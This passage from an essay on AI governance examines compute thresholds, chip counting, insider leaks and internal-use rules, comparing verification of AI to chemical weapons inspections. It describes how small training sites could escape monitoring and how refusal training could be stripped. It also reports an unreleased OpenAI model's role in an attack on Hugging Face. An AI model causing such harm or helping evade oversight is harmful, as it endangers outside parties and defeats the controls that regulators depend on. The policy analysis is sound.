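On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the same figure from Kaplan's post. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June. McCandlish expected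 the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

"Most" leaves room for larger models, so that statement and Sacks's estimate of around 10²⁷ operations for the leading models could both be true. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations might therefore still cover the largest runs, but it would miss several models that many regulators would want to know about.

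The problem grows as training methods improve. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. After *t* years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

After two years, reaching the same capability takes 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, operations, so the old threshold is 36 times too high to catch it. At this rate, cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for only about 15 months of progress.

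The effect on inspections is just as large. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and training lasts 90 days, the original run needs about 32,000 chips. Two years later, the equivalent run needs about 900. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, electricity demand falls from 48 megawatts to about 1.35. The original site would be hard to hide from an electricity company, but the later one could pass for an ordinary factory. It would also have fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to monitor.

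backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the gloomy conclusion that unmonitored computers may already be enough for dangerous systems. That goes too far on this evidence. Anthropic's models came from a company with expert staff and a large budget for experiments, and the figure for a finished model does not include all the failed attempts. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Somebody with 900 chips might not get the full sixfold saving each year.

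One response is to limit all the computing power a company uses for research, including its experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for this kind of rule, using a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

If AI doubled the available research labour and a rule halved the compute for experiments, research would progress at 2⁰·⁵⁵ × 0.5⁰·⁴⁵, or about 1.07, times its original speed. The compute limit would offset nearly all the gain from AI labour. The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are assumptions. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to separate research from ordinary customer use on the same chips.

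Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to work indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor frontier AI development while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later spread to smaller developers. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip production and expensive experiments on new algorithms, but this would burden legitimate users much more.

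### Chips, precursors and insiders

The advanced AI chip is the closest match to a chemical precursor. Both have lawful uses and pass through suppliers who keep records. Chips are in some ways easier to control. The most advanced ones have fewer other uses than electricity, which AI also requires, and inspectors can count the same chip again next year, whereas a factory uses up its precursors.

Counting the chips would still leave gaps like those in Syria's false declaration. The number of missing chips is the number manufactured, minus those that inspectors have located and those that have worn out or been destroyed. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the largest maker, shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. An error of 1 per cent would be about 40,000 chips, more than the 32,000 in the earlier example. Many of the missing chips might be broken or too weak for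 the purpose, but after Iraq in 2003, inspectors would have good reason not to assume either that the chips were hidden or that they had been destroyed.

Insiders may be the best source for AI, as Mirzayanov was for Novichoks. OpenAI credited 287 people for its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows of a forbidden project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

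1 − 0.99ⁿ

By this formula, the chance of a leak is about 94 per cent for 287 people but only 18 per cent for a team of 20. The Soviet programme stayed secret for two decades, which suggests that careful selection and fear can make the real chance far lower. AI may also shrink the teams. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it, but anyone planning a breach could try to remove that training first.

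Disarmament would be much harder to verify for AI than for chemical weapons. The OPCW could watch machines destroy the last declared munition in Kentucky, after which the chemical inside no longer existed as a weapon. If a company deleted a forbidden model, inspectors could confirm that the files were gone from the computers they examined, but a copy might remain on a disk elsewhere. They could look for the chips needed to run the copy, but this would help only if its owner used it on a large scale.

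A chemical shell in a bunker harms nobody outside unless it leaks or someone fires it. An AI model can cause harm outside the company that made it even before release, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did in the attack on Hugging Face. It can also help design its successor, which is why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule on internal use. Under the rule, according to Faisal, companies would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

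Researchers could break that rule just by starting work early on computers they already owned. The building, the chips and the electricity bill might look the same before and after the deadline, so detecting a breach would depend on staff, embedded evaluators or records the company could not alter. An honest company would also need them to show that it had complied. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November, for example, and a satellite photograph could not have shown that it kept its commitment.
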